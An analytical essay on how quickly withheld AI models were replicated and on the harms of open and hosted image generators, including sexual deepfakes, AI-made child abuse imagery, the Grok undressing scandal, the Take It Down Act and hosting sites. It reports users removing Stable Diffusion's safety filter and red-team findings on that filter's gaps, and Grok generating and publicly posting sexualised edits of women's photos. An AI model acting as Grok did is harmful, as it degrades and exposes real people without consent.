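GPT-2 was the first well-known test of restricting a model that others could copy. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019, and by August two master's students at Brown University had trained their own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, says that the students had no previous experience with language models and that the computing, which Google donated, would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students adapted the code of a public model, Grover, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

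Two beginners copied OpenAI's model and published their weights more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They argued that many other people could do the same, which their own success makes hard to dispute. They also argued that models of this kind were the best tools for detecting the text they generated.

An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich had been working on another copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release it on 1 July 2019 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". People tried to convince him, and he withheld the model. His decision couldn't keep such a model from the public for long when others were doing the same work, but it shows that a lab's reasons for caution can influence people it doesn't control.

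GPT-3 took much longer to match. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had a better model within seven months but kept it private. Meta released an equally good one, OPT-175B, after 23 months, in May 2022, and researchers could download its weights after getting approval. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by finding people with the right experience. OpenAI's final training run had cost about $12 million by Rethink Priorities' estimate. Meta's cost only about $1.7 million, mostly because chips had improved in the meantime.

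DALL-E Mini appeared six or seven months after DALL-E. OpenAI announced DALL-E on 5 January 2021, Weights & Biases' report on DALL-E Mini dates from 18 July, and the first public version followed at the end of that month. Dayma wasn't working on the model for most of that time, and the final training run took three days. But a replication lag should be measured until someone else has a comparable model, and DALL-E Mini's blurry pictures weren't comparable with OpenAI's.

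The most important copy was Stable Diffusion, from the London start-up Stability AI. OpenAI published its paper on DALL-E 2 on 13 April 2022, and Stability AI planned to release its weights on 22 August, a little over four months later. The two models were close in quality but not equal. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks generators by asking people to choose between pairs of pictures, and turns their choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, people should prefer its picture with probability

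1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On the leaderboard, DALL-E 2 has a rating of 542 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, has 455, so people would choose DALL-E 2's picture about 62% of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, has 548. On this measure, an open-weight model took eight months, counting from April, to match DALL-E 2. The leaderboard dates its DALL-E 2 entry to September, and if the April version was worse, the true lag was shorter.

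Stable Diffusion was only partly a "copycat" of DALL-E 2. Its central method came from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues had posted in December 2021, four months before the DALL-E 2 paper. Three of them had also designed the VQGAN that Dayma used. According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration, so OpenAI's demonstration probably brought the release forward. But a similar model might well have appeared in 2022 or 2023 without that demonstration.

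| Withheld model | Copy or rival | Lag | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Brown students' model, August 2019 | 6 months | About equal |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | About equal |
| DALL-E, January 2021 | DALL-E Mini, July 2021 | Under 7 months | Much worse |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Just over 4 months | Somewhat worse |
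| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, December 2022 | About 8 months | About equal |

### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests, mostly of language and reasoning.

The gap is wider for some abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills in mid-2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed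 to be catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

The lag seems to be longer for image generators. The best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in September 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, with a rating of 1035. Google's closed Nano Banana Pro had reached 1100 the previous November, so the open model was at least ten months behind. People would prefer the open model's picture to one from OpenAI's best generator, rated 1195, about 28% of the time. But the open model is still far more realistic than DALL-E 2, which OpenAI considered too risky for the public in 2022, and people would prefer its picture to DALL-E 2's about 94% of the time.

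All of these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, but they don't predict when open models will match today's best closed ones. AISI expressed the same reservation about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were far better at hacking than their predecessors.

### What a few months are good for

Software companies can use a delay of months to fix the flaws that a closed model finds, which is why AISI treats the lag as preparation time. But the fixes have to reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes in the browser's code but hadn't yet sent them out as updates.

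A software update can't protect people from fake photographs, but before others copy a restricted model, social networks can write rules, hire moderators and set up a way for victims to report pictures, and researchers can train software to detect the model's output. Some of that work may not carry over to the copy. In tests of open image generators, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining a detector on one model's pictures helped, but the improvement carried over poorly to other models. A detector trained on DALL-E 2 could therefore have been of limited use against Stable Diffusion.

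Legislation takes much longer. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that this gave lawmakers a chance to respond, even though it predicted that someone would publish a copy within a few months. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a US law against sexual deepfakes, in May 2025, 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Websites had another year to set up the removal procedure it required, for a total of 45 months, so even GPT-3's 23-month lag would have been too short.

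The same article conceded that governments and large companies could gain the most from flooding the internet with generated text and were also best able to train their own models. A lab's restriction mostly delays people who can't build a model themselves. Those are the people likely to make sexual pictures of classmates and former partners, so a delay is more useful against that abuse than against a foreign intelligence service.

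OpenAI used the months when DALL-E 2 had a waiting list to improve the model's filters. It dropped the list five weeks after the planned release of Stable Diffusion's weights. By then, turning people away achieved less, because anyone OpenAI refused could use Stable Diffusion, which Hugging Face opened to everyone that September on a web page with a filter.

### What a release adds to existing tools

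The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Critics of DALL-E Mini pointed to everything harmful it could draw, including kinds of pictures that were already easy to find. Supporters of open release sometimes make the opposite mistake and assume that a new tool adds nothing because Photoshop exists.

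DALL-E Mini added little risk for most of the harms its critics feared. In June 2022, someone who wanted a convincing fake photograph could already get a better one from image-editing software or a face-swapping program. The harms it did add were insulting pictures made to order and many stereotyped pictures shown to a mass audience, which its low image quality did least to prevent.

Stable Diffusion had a stricter licence than DALL-E Mini and a filter for finished pictures, but unlike DALL-E Mini, it could draw realistic people. It could also fill in or extend part of an existing photograph, and users could train it further on a particular person with a technique called DreamBooth. Casper and colleagues, who compare Photoshop to a musket and Stable Diffusion to an assault rifle, say that three to five pictures were enough for this and that earlier methods had needed much more data, time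 or skill.

The number of pictures required also affects who can become a victim. According to 404 Media, making a sexual fake of Taylor Swift around January 2018 took thousands of pictures of her face, powerful hardware and a lot of patience. Few schoolteachers have as many pictures online as Swift does, but most people have five. Stable Diffusion's open weights therefore made private individuals practical targets, which they could not be with DALL-E Mini because it smeared faces.

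The harm from a release also depends on how much sooner it makes a model available. If a release allows 1,000 extra abusive pictures a month, and a rival would have published an equally capable model six months later anyway, the release adds about 6,000 pictures in total. Casper and colleagues accept that generators for offensive pictures were "probably always inevitable" but reply that they needn't have come so soon. For DALL-E Mini, the gap before a comparable model appeared was very short, since Stable Diffusion overtook it within about three months of its going viral.

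The argument that someone else would release a similar model anyway can become an excuse. If ten developers each release a dangerous model because one of the other nine would have done so, the release was inevitable only because they all thought that way. The argument is stronger when a named rival has a model ready than when it rests on a general feeling that progress can't be stopped.

### Stable Diffusion without its filter

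Stability AI at first planned to control who got the weights. Casper and colleagues write that applicants had to register with an email address and explain why they wanted access. Then someone leaked the weights a few days before the planned release, so the application process made little difference.

Stable Diffusion's safety filter was a separate program that compared each finished picture with a list of forbidden concepts and blacked it out if it was too similar. This can work on a company's server, where users can't change the program, but people running Stable Diffusion on their own computers could delete that step. Rando and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) that the filter looked only for sexual content and ignored violence and gore.

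Within weeks, people were making realistic pornography with the model, and Reddit had banned several forums for it under its rules against intimate pictures made without consent. *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque* (Smith, 2023) quotes the Stability AI chief executive's response to such criticism: "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". Even a small percentage of millions of users is a lot of people, and their victims have no control over how many there are.

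Mostaque's stronger argument for openness was about access. OpenAI was blocking users in Ukraine, and he pointed out that if it had been the only provider, a country under attack would have had no access to image generators. He expected people in India, Thailand and elsewhere to rely on open models. Nobody can withdraw weights once they have been downloaded, which protects access for a designer in Kyiv but also for a stalker.

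The most serious evidence of harm from open weights concerns sexual abuse images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, reported in October 2023 that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated pictures in a month. It examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. It said offenders could legally download everything they needed and make as many pictures as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it. Offenders working this way don't need an account that a hosted service could close.

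Stability AI couldn't undo the first release of Stable Diffusion by restricting later versions. It removed much of the sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and many users complained, but they could keep using earlier versions. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) found that versions 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022, were still among the five most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face in June 2024.

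### What open models draw when asked

Schneider and Hagendorff tested those five models and the five most downloaded from Civitai, a website where users share modified image generators. They ran 50 prompts for nudity, sex, violence and embarrassing scenes with public figures, which produced 24,000 pictures. None of the models refused a prompt. On average, a commercial moderation program rated only 35.5% of the pictures safe. The share was highest for Stable Diffusion 3, at 55%, and lowest for a modified model called Epic Realism, at 18%.

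The pictures of public figures were mostly harmless because the models couldn't draw the celebrities realistically. But Schneider and Hagendorff used general-purpose models. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular woman would first train the model further on her photographs, and the study didn't test models trained that way.

Leng and colleagues compared two recent versions of Stable Diffusion with five open models of a newer type that combines a language model and an image generator in one network. They switched off all external filters and had each model make ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts chosen to produce unsafe pictures. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61% from Janus Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

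The older type often failed to follow complicated prompts and produced garbled text or meaningless pixels. The moderation software counted these pictures as safe, although this didn't reflect greater caution. In a follow-up test with 50 crude prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced such damaged pictures 80% of the time, and 75.5% of the time when the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones. Janus Pro never produced them. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero for unsafe pictures because they couldn't follow the instructions.

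Dayma's defence of DALL-E Mini relied on the same kind of safety, but he considered only picture quality. Leng and colleagues' results show that a model's ability to interpret prompts also matters. Janus Pro is rated below DALL-E 2 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, but it correctly interpreted requests that a model with much better image quality did not.

### Grok

The biggest scandal so far involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. The scandal did not involve open weights. In late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly under the woman's post.

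The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Chance hardly affects the first figure because the sample is so large, but the definition of "sexualised" does. The group counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it couldn't tell how many of the people had consented or how many of the original photographs were already revealing. The figure for children is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put it anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Even the lowest of these numbers is appalling for a mainstream product over less than two weeks.

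Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, as did California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. X first limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, so anyone who paid could still make abusive images. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers.

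xAI could have made that change before the launch. OpenAI's generators could edit photographs too, and OpenAI had spent years working on checks for such requests. The harm came from weak safeguards, and from a design that put the tool next to the victims' photographs and published the results automatically. People needed no powerful computer and no knowledge of DreamBooth. For the same reason, most people used DALL-E Mini through Dayma's demo and not by downloading the weights. A careless hosted service can therefore do more damage in two weeks than open weights that only enthusiasts know how to use.

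But xAI could also stop it by changing the service for every user at once, and did so when the pressure was high enough. Stability AI could never do that. Campaigners could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them in public, but nobody can count what people make with Stable Diffusion at home. The best-documented scandals will therefore tend to involve hosted services, even if open models do as much harm.

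It often isn't clear which kind of tool made a picture. After the Taylor Swift fakes spread in January 2024, 404 Media wrote that people made such pictures with either free online tools from tech giants or open-source software. Better safeguards would help with the tech giants' tools. For open-source software, the remaining options are to act against the people who publish the pictures, the websites that carry them and the hosts that distribute the models.

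### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, whether genuine or computer-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites that carry users' posts have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

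A victim can report a picture without knowing which model made it, so the law works equally well for Grok and Stable Diffusion. But she has to find the picture first, and it can spread widely in the two days allowed for removal. The law also doesn't forbid making a fake and keeping it, and it places no duty on the model's developer.

The law's definitions leave other gaps. A generated picture counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a genuine one, so sexual pictures from DALL-E Mini would probably have been legal. The picture must also show nudity or sexual conduct. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis. These humiliated the women but didn't necessarily meet that test. During the Grok scandal, the British government said it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate pictures without consent, which covers fakes even if nobody publishes them.

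### Hosts

The websites that host an open model are the last point where anyone can easily restrict it. They can't recall copies already downloaded, but most people who want a model get it from one of a few such sites.

Hugging Face faced this problem in the same month that DALL-E Mini went viral. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained GPT-4chan on millions of posts from 4chan's politics board, then used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages there without disclosing that they were bots. Delangue wrote on the model's page that, after much internal debate, Hugging Face would leave the model up because the page warned about its problems, but would turn off the test widget to make it harder to use. After more criticism, the company disabled access altogether. TIME reported that GPT-4chan had violated the company's terms.

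Hugging Face's staff took the same step for DALL-E Mega a few weeks later, turning off its widget. This stops casual users from trying prompts on a web page, but people with the skill to download and run the model can still use it. That is a sensible compromise for a model whose main risk is offensive images. It is much less useful for one that can produce convincing sexual fakes, because a few determined users can do great harm with it.

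Delangue told TIME that he didn't want to repeat the social networks' mistake of "thinking that technology is value neutral". Hugging Face's content rules have since become more explicit. They forbid sexual content involving children and sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. Creators can require users to apply for access, and the company can disable a model that breaks the rules.

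Such rules are hard to enforce when users can copy a model to another website. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. The ban cleared the largest collection of such models from the site, which no safety warning or licence had done. But by July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again.
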